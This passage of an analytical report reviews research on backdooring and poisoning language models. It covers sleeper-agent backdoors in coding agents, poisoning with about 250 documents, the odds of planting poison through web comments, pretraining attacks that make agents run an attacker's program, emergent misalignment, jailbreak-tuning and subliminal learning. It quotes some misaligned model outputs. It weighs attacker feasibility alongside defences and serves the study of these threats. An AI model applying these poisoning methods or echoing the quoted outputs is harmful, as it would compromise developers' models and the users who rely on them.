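Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a one-point change is not meaningful. Zhan and colleagues report a similar 2025 result from Boisvert and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made web agents better at their tasks but barely affected the backdoor.

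An attacker who wants to steal a password has to succeed only once, so even a rate of 7% could be enough. If the agent encountered the trigger ten times and each encounter were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 52%. At a rate of 20%, it would be about 89%. The true figures may be lower, because an agent that fails to respond to the trigger once may well fail again in similar code.

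An attacker would also have to get somebody to use the model. On a standard set of software problems, the clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7%, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. A developer who compared the two would have no reason to choose the backdoored one. The smaller models showed no such drop, but their clean versions had solved none of the problems.

Developers can't rely on backdoors fading, either. Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker can make a backdoor last longer by preparing the model for the developer's later training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time after that training, compared with 20% without the preparation.

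### Why defenders learned more than attackers

The sleeper-agent paper gave attackers a reason to try building durable backdoors, but it more strongly supports a warning to defenders that safety training may not remove backdoors from a model of unknown origin. One surviving backdoor is enough to show this, and different teams have now reported several. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* draws the same conclusion from the paper and adds that the paper does not show how common malicious releases are.

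An attacker needs a backdoor that works on his own model and survives his victim's training. The replications show that changing the optimiser or the data can determine whether it does, so he would still have to run his own tests, as he could have done before 2024. Anthropic's results mostly gave him confidence, along with the idea of using a date as the trigger. Security researchers have since applied that idea to agents. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent to make a hidden call that leaks data once the stated year is 2026, then studied how to detect it.

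The work by Zhan and colleagues is probably more useful than the original paper to an attacker who wants a durable backdoor. They describe a way to make a backdoor last, which they tested on agents that do real damage, and their code is public.

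## Does needing only a fixed number of poisoned documents make attacks practical?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. This is the gibberish study by Anthropic and partners including researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich. Researchers who poisoned pretraining data before October 2025 usually set the amount of poison as a percentage. If the percentage determined success, large models would be harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poison.

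### Seventy-two models

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. That is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount, to see whether extra clean text would protect a model of the same size. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times because the outcome depends partly on chance.

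To measure how well the trigger produced gibberish, the team used perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p1 to pN, then

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Fluent prose has a lower perplexity than random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

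The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Anthropic's chart shows the smallest increase, about 240 by the end of training, on the smallest model, compared with roughly 400 to 500 on the other three. With 500 documents this gap closed, and the increases at all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

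The point in training at which gibberish began is more informative than the final scores. The two largest models began producing it after training on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a run that contained only 100 ended too soon. The smallest model began after 150 to 250, whether it trained on half the usual amount of clean text, the usual amount or double. A model with four times as much clean text didn't need more poisoned documents, as it should have if the percentage of poison were decisive.

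Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text in their training data. If that is right, the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant because these two effects roughly balance in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They may not balance at 500 billion, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

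The team also tested a second behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it a little further on poisoned text. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But poison made up 0.1% to 5% of the text in these short runs, far more than an outsider could hope to insert.

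### How surprising is 250?

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

The best earlier evidence came from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then tested whether the effects lasted through ordinary post-training. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, three of their four attacks measurably changed the finished chatbot. One made it produce gibberish, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third made it favour a chosen product or a false claim. The fourth, meant to make it comply with harmful requests, did not survive post-training. They tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%.

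The table converts these rates into documents of 1,680 tokens. The last column uses NIST's example of a training set of 11 trillion tokens.

| What an attacker is assumed to need | Poisoned tokens in 260 billion | Documents in 260 billion | Documents in 11 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the text | 260 million | about 155,000 | about 6.5 million |
| 0.001% of the text | 2.6 million | about 1,550 | about 65,000 |
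| 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 | 250, if the number stays fixed |

The requirement for the largest model fell by a factor of about 620 relative to an assumed poisoning rate of 0.1%, but by a factor of only six relative to 0.001%. The lower rate is the fairer starting point because the 2025 study also used gibberish.

The two studies agree even better when poison is measured in tokens rather than as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was a million tokens of poison. A tenth of that, 100,000 tokens, did not clearly work. Souly and colleagues found that 168,000 tokens (100 documents) were too few and 420,000 were enough, which puts their threshold between the two amounts Zhang and colleagues tested. The match is only rough, because Zhang and colleagues used shorter documents and measured success after post-training.

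All the models in the 2024 study trained on the same amount of text, so its results couldn't show whether an attack needs a fixed percentage of poisoned documents or a fixed number. The newer experiments could, and the difference becomes large as training sets grow. At 11 trillion tokens, an attacker who needs to poison 0.001% of the training data has to supply about 65,000 documents, while one who needs a fixed number still has to supply only 250. However, 11 trillion tokens is 42 times the team's largest training set, and nobody has published a test of the finding at the scale where it would help an attacker most.

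### Fine-tuning and further clean training

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The amount of clean data also had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through the company's public service, though it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. When they taught it to switch to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at every dataset size. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold of about 50 examples for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

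Wan and colleagues' attack on instruction tuning used 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data. Souly and colleagues' finding suggests that the number of examples mattered more than their share of the data. The finding may not extend to Rando and Tramèr's attack on human ratings, because Souly and colleagues did not test that stage.

The number also differs from one developer to another. In one set of runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how far training moved the model's weights at each step. The developer chooses that setting, and an outsider can't see it.

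Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Training directed against the bad behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team taught models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The test was easy for the defender, who knew what the backdoor did. An unsuspecting developer would not think to train against German answers, although ordinary safety training does work against compliance with harmful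 requests.

The figure of 250 comes from gibberish backdoors that the team never put through post-training, so the study doesn't show whether they would survive it. They might well survive, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack did.

The evidence doesn't support claims that 250 documents can permanently corrupt a model of any size. Further clean training weakened the backdoors wherever the researchers tried it. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and no published pretraining poisoning experiment appears to have used a larger one by October 2026. In *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute claimed success only for the models tested.

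### Was the number of documents ever the obstacle?

Anthropic argued that attackers' main difficulty was access to training data, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make that page bigger. It also argued that poisoning favours defenders.

This is a good argument when the attacker controls a source that developers are sure to use. If a program writes the pages, publishing 155,000 costs little more than publishing 250. Zhang and colleagues used Carlini and colleagues' work to estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of one pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone, so such an attacker could already have supplied 0.1%.

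The example of the bigger page is weaker. The team always spread the poison over at least 100 documents, never just one. In the Pythia runs, poisoned examples were less effective when each training step contained many of them. The team suggests this is because a model may have to see the poison in many separate steps before it learns the behaviour. If so, one enormous page would be a poor substitute for 250 ordinary ones.

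The number of documents needed matters a great deal to an attacker who has no source he can reliably poison. If each page he tries to alter has a probability p of carrying his text into the training set, and he needs n poisoned pages there, he has to try about n/p pages. Reducing n by a factor of 620 therefore helps him as much as making each attempt 620 times as likely to succeed.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated p for an attacker who posts comments under other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies of the pages with their own. Converting the pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of these planted comments. Filters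 from an openly documented training pipeline then kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments. Getting 1,550 poisoned documents in would mean trying about 1.2 million pages, and getting 155,000 in would mean trying about 120 million. Graf and colleagues consider it feasible to try between 100,000 and a million pages with automated commenting, so by their estimate, needing only a fixed number of documents makes an otherwise implausible campaign plausible.

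But their calculation combines two experiments that used poisoned text of very different lengths. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with one short poisoned comment each would plant a backdoor. The simulation also left out spam filters and moderators, which would remove some of the comments before a crawler collected them. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted claims favouring a brand remained.

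Anthropic was therefore right that access is difficult, but wrong to treat it as separate from the number of documents, except for attackers with a guaranteed source. Such sources may also make up a smaller share of training data than they once did. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent dataset, so an attacker who rewrote all of it would still poison less than 0.1% of the documents. An attacker could also recruit site owners to host poisoned documents, as the Poison Fountain campaign has tried to do.

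### Behaviour that would do real damage

Some kinds of damage still depend on the percentage of training text that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied how corrupted text with no trigger makes a model worse at ordinary language. The loss of quality grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share, and the shares tested were larger than those in the backdoor studies. So someone who wants to make a model worse for everybody can't do it with a fixed 250 documents. A backdoor probably needs fewer poisoned documents because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so almost nothing in the training set contradicts the poison.

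A criminal would want a backdoor that does more than produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then turned the models into agents through post-training on clean data.

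With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test tasks when the trigger was ordinary text that the user's own request would contain. It did so on 10.5% when the trigger was an odd string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Both figures overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because the agent had 32 attempts at each task and one command was enough to count. If every attempt had the same chance, the success rates per attempt would be about 8% and 0.35%. An attacker who needs only one success might be satisfied with either. The poisoned agent did as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tasks, so a standard test of its abilities would not have exposed the poisoning.

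The 0.1% of the text that was poisoned in this experiment came to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. The team also tried smaller amounts with the odd string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of tasks, and with 50,000, on 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably noise, but the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study, yet they had very little effect here, where the behaviour was harmful and the model had gone through post-training.

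The 2025 study by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that poisoned behaviour survives post-training, as they say in the paper, although Hu and colleagues cite it for that claim. Hu and colleagues' own experiments now provide better evidence.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to poison. With the ordinary-text trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they poisoned pretraining text to favour one brand over another. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through clean fine-tuning, while their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. In the largest model, 0.1% poison raised the preference for the chosen brand from 52.5% to 71.5%, but after fine-tuning it was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% in an unpoisoned model. The behaviours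 and training differed too much for either result to refute the other, but an attacker can't assume that a larger model will be easier to poison.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning a leading model more plausible but doesn't show that so little text could teach it to steal data.

It is not yet known whether harmful behaviour also needs only a fixed number of documents, because Hu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, trained every model on the same amount of text. If the number is fixed, their 500,000 documents might be enough for a training set of any size. If the percentage matters instead, an attacker would need about 55 million documents for a training set of 11 trillion tokens. Even to get 500,000 included, an attacker who relies on comments would have to try posting them on nearly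 400 million pages, at Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion.

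## What does emergent misalignment offer someone who fine-tunes a model for harm?

An attacker who poisons a model's training data usually gets a model that does roughly what the examples show, such as writing gibberish or insecure code. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad misaligned behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. If the effect is reliable, an attacker could use a dull-looking dataset to do more damage than anyone who read the data would expect.

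### Six thousand coding tasks

The team adapted its 6,000 training examples from the data used to train the sleeper agents' code backdoor. In each example, a user asks for ordinary help with a program, and the assistant replies only with code that contains an undisclosed security flaw. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In one such answer, the model suggested that a user who complained about their husband hire a hitman.

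The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot with the model and the questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. A journal referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o scored about 3% or less on a second set of 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance. The team replied with results for GPT-4.1, which scored much higher than GPT-4o on those questions too.

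To find the cause, the team trained three other kinds of model. The first was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The second was trained on the same insecure code, but the user's request gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a class on computer security. Neither gave misaligned answers in the main tests, so the team concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code. The third was a "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It complied with far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it was less misaligned on most other tests.

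When models were trained to write insecure code only in response to a trigger, they were misaligned only when the trigger appeared.

### Higher rates and smaller models

The original dataset worked poorly on open-weight models. Even the most strongly affected, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of all its answers were incoherent. Turner and colleagues therefore wrote three new datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Like the original, they pair ordinary questions with harmful answers.

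A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these datasets, gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent. The misbehaviour spread beyond the training topic. After the extreme sports training, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in all nine models they tested, which came from three families. The Gemma models were the most resistant. The smallest model had 500 million parameters, and one with a billion gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. So an attacker wouldn't need a leading model or a large budget to produce emergent misalignment. The new datasets are also public.

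### Why the misbehaviour spreads

One explanation is that the model learns a character rather than a task. According to Betley and colleagues, OpenAI researchers looked for internal features that grew stronger when GPT-4o trained on insecure code, and one of these was a "toxic persona" feature that then became active on unrelated questions. A test described in the conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment* fits this explanation. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained. When the format of the examples implied that an assistant had written the insecure code, 58% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 6% when the format labelled both speakers as users.

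Another explanation is that models learn general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one subject, and is more stable.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea of a persona. It found that the closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the worse the answers were after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). It also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

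Other results also suggest that misalignment depends on how closely the test questions resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only number sequences produced by a model instructed to be evil. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions used the same format as the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested the models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When the test questions had a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A good reason for the request therefore did not make the data safe for GPT-4.1, so intention can't be the whole explanation.

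An attacker doesn't need to know which theory is right, but would care how far the misbehaviour spreads. If that depends largely on how close a subject is to the one used in fine-tuning, most of the harm will be near the fine-tuning subject. The attacker can't use any of the theories to predict what the model will do when it misbehaves.

### Misaligned models and models without refusals

The jailbroken comparison model came from work by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024). They fine-tuned models on mostly harmless data with a small share of harmful examples, which cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT models to below 4%. The first version of their paper also introduced jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be especially susceptible to a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to answer when it would normally refuse.

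The full study of jailbreak-tuning is now a separate paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning*, in which Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (specific, convincing and without any refusal), and the strongest form of the attack consistently scored close to 1. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took from one and a half to four hours. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked did about as well on a test of general knowledge after the attack as before it.

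Someone who wants help with a crime has good reason to prefer this to emergent misalignment. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave bad answers to one in five of the questions the researchers had chosen, and Betley and colleagues say that such models typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests. The models also answer factual questions less truthfully than the original model, so a criminal who asked one for instructions might get wrong ones.

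The jailbroken model is also easier to control, because its owner chooses what harm it does by asking for it. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so the owner of an emergently misaligned model can only wait and see what it produces.

A defender can notice an emergently misaligned model that has no trigger in ordinary conversation, while a jailbroken model can seem normal until somebody asks it for something harmful. But developers who run fine-tuning services do test models with harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues report that OpenAI tested their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, detected harmful behaviour and disabled the models.

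Training data that causes emergent misalignment is harder to detect than data that jailbreaks a model. Moderation systems are built to look for harmful requests with helpful answers. Insecure code or slightly wrong medical advice is much less conspicuous, and OpenAI's classifiers did not flag the datasets that Betley and colleagues uploaded. An attacker can also make either behaviour appear only in response to a trigger, which makes the finished model harder to test. Murphy and colleagues found that a trigger sometimes made a jailbroken model more harmful, and they note that emergent misalignment in the original experiments was far stronger with a trigger than without one.

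### An attacker who holds the weights

If an attacker wants a model that misbehaves on every subject, emergent misalignment saves him from having to write harmful training examples on many subjects. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the effect creates "an easy path for bad actors" to misalign a model across the board. The path is easy, but an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights could already get the same result by fine-tuning it on a wider range of harmful examples. He could also already remove its refusals or train in a backdoor that does one profitable thing.

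An attacker would also have little obvious use for the resulting model. A model that praises Nazis when users say they are bored will soon lose its users. A version that misbehaves only when it sees a trigger would stay in use longer, but the attacker still couldn't choose what harm it did. It would best suit somebody who wants to embarrass the company behind a product and doesn't mind what the product says.

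A customer of a fine-tuning service has slightly more to gain from emergent misalignment, because he has to get his data past the provider. Kaczér and colleagues warn that it gives such customers a broadly misaligned model and is hard to detect from the data. That is true, but the model would probably still refuse to help the customer with something forbidden. The warning applies better to a customer who plans to have other people use the model.

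### A narrow dataset in someone else's fine-tuning

The other attacker publishes or sells a dataset, or contributes examples to one, and somebody else trains a model on it. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on health questions and answers. A reviewer notices that some of the answers are slightly wrong and concludes that, at worst, the model will sometimes give slightly wrong medical advice. She may be underestimating the harm, because emergent misalignment may also make the model behave badly on subjects that the dataset never mentions.

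In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, the referees pressed the team on how emergent misalignment relates to data poisoning. The first referee found the relationship "very unclear". Researchers already knew that a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, so the referee asked whether most fine-tuning attacks would also count as emergent misalignment. The referee could also imagine the paper leading to work on simple poisoning attacks whose data has a meaning people can recognise.

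The team replied that the earlier attacks weaken a model's protection against misuse. A model trained to comply with harmful requests generalises narrowly. It complies with other harmful requests but doesn't become malicious towards ordinary users. An emergently misaligned model behaves badly on completely different topics, in ways that have only misalignment in common with the training data. The referee asked for clearer definitions of "safe" and "misaligned" and recommended that the journal accept the paper.

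The experiments support the reply's claim that the two kinds of model behave differently. But emergent misalignment results from the training data, regardless of how the data got there, so an attacker can cause it through data poisoning. The team accepted this elsewhere in its replies, naming three threats: deliberate poisoning, malicious fine-tuning, and accidental poisoning through examples written by a faulty model.

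The second referee doubted that the finding had much practical value, arguing that nobody would fine-tune a product on insecure code alone. The referee also noted that a realistic dataset would contain only a small fraction of bad examples, and that the paper had not tested this case. The authors agreed that the risk was low when people choose their data carefully, and said that practical value wasn't their main contribution. The evidence they cited on mixed data supported the referee's point. In the OpenAI team's experiments, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, or 25% were bad medical advice. An outsider could rarely supply that much of somebody else's dataset.

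Dubiński and colleagues later showed that these thresholds depended on the test questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the usual eight questions, first unchanged and then with an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, code format |
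|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they still found some of it when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The models had in effect acquired an unplanned backdoor, triggered by any reminder of the training data. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

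This helps an attacker in two ways. The victim would mix the bad examples with good ones anyway, so the finished model would pass the standard tests. The cues that trigger the bad behavior may also be common in real use. If the victim is building a coding assistant, for example, nearly every request will look like code.

An outsider would still struggle to supply even 5% of a fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues found that some backdoors need only a fixed number of bad examples, regardless of the size of the training set. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of bad data, so their results don't show whether the same is true of emergent misalignment.

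The broad misbehaviour is also less dependable than the narrow behaviour that causes it. After training only on insecure code, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of cases and gave misaligned answers in 20%. An attacker who wanted flaws in the victim's software would get them directly from this training. He would probably regard strange remarks about enslaving humans as a nuisance, since they might lead the victim to investigate. The remarks would also do the victim more damage than the attacker intended.

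### What defenders can do during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared five methods that a fine-tuning service could apply to every customer's job. A good method should prevent broad misalignment and still let the model learn what the customer wants to teach it.

Two of them reduced emergent misalignment by about 95% in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The first adds a pattern of activations associated with evil answers while the model trains, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. It worked well when the model was trained on example answers but badly with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but with this method the score stayed at 66% or fell.

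The second method mixes in extra harmless examples, equal to 5% of the customer's data. The team chose examples that were much less probable under misaligned models than under an aligned one. Customers' tasks were largely unaffected, and Kaczér and colleagues recommend this method overall. It was less effective on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the reduction averaged about 87% across the four datasets. After training on bad medical advice, that model still gave misaligned answers 7.9% of the time, compared with 35.4% without the defence. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

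A third method penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. It suppressed most of the misalignment, but the model couldn't learn a form of arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. A provider that used this method for all its customers might disappoint those whose tasks are unusual.

The recommended method deliberately preserves the narrow behaviour, even when that behaviour is harmful, because some customers have legitimate reasons to train a model on bad examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, the method cut misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0% to 0.3%, but about half of the answers to coding questions were harmful with or without it. The method would therefore not stop a poisoner who only wanted insecure code.

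Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting bad training examples, as developers normally would, with replacing them with correct answers to the same questions. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless conversation, with a quarter of the bad examples either deleted or corrected. Correcting them reduced emergent misalignment more than deleting them did. A short round of training on corrections also repaired an already poisoned model better than the same amount of training on general conversation. Developers have to find the bad examples first, though, and some may matter more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues that sorting training data into benign and harmful examples is too simple to explain which ones cause emergent misalignment.

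Another defence is inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model to behave badly during training, so that the bad examples look like obedience to an instruction. Anthropic has used it in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way showed no misalignment on ordinary tests, but that harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest, could bring the misalignment back.

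Further training on good data worked better. After training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the ordinary format, and 0.41% of its answers in the code format were misaligned. Standard test questions would probably miss a rate that low, so a developer who has fine-tuned a model on outside data should also test it with questions that resemble that data.

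## Can an attacker pass traits to a model through unrelated data?

A dataset that causes emergent misalignment contains bad examples that a careful reviewer could find. But in July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that has no visible connection with the trait and in which reviewers find nothing wrong. They called this subliminal learning.

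### Owls in a list of numbers

The experiment imitates distillation, a common practice in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is a cheap way to make a capable model, and developers often filter the outputs first so that the student doesn't pick up the teacher's faults.

Cloud and colleagues took two copies of the same model and told one, the teacher, in its prompt that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned the other copy on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

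According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version published in *Nature*, students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

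The team repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still became misaligned. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes a student model that proposed to end suffering by eliminating humanity. In another version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The team kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but the student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version matters more to an attacker because people fine-tune models on worked maths solutions, and hardly anyone fine-tunes on random numbers.

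### Why the starting point matters

A model uses the same weights to choose animals and numbers, so a change that makes it favour owls also slightly alters which numbers it produces. If a student model has the same weights as the teacher had before that change, training it to produce the teacher's numbers tends to push its weights in the same direction, and it comes to favour owls too.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that both models start from weights w, and that a small change d gave the teacher its trait, so that its weights are w + d. For a given input, let J be the table of numbers that shows how much each output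 changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, a small step of size η changes its weights by

s = η JᵀJd

Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

d · s = η |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the teacher's trait has changed the output for that input. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, so the right-hand side is no longer a square and the student could move either way.

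The theorem covers only one tiny training step, and a real training run takes thousands. It also doesn't show that the student will change enough for the trait to be noticeable. But the team found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any pictures of them or on the teacher's digit classifications.

### Transfer between different models

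The cases where transfer failed fit the theorem. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preferences to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a student based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, and Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model).

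Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A Qwen student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a Nemotron student whose teacher had no special training. Nemotron was able to learn the task, reaching 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting.

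The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough to move a student some way towards its teacher, but not that one is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point isn't necessary. They used families of small open models that differ in known ways, such as their initial weights or the order of their training text. In the Pythia family, they compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

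| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

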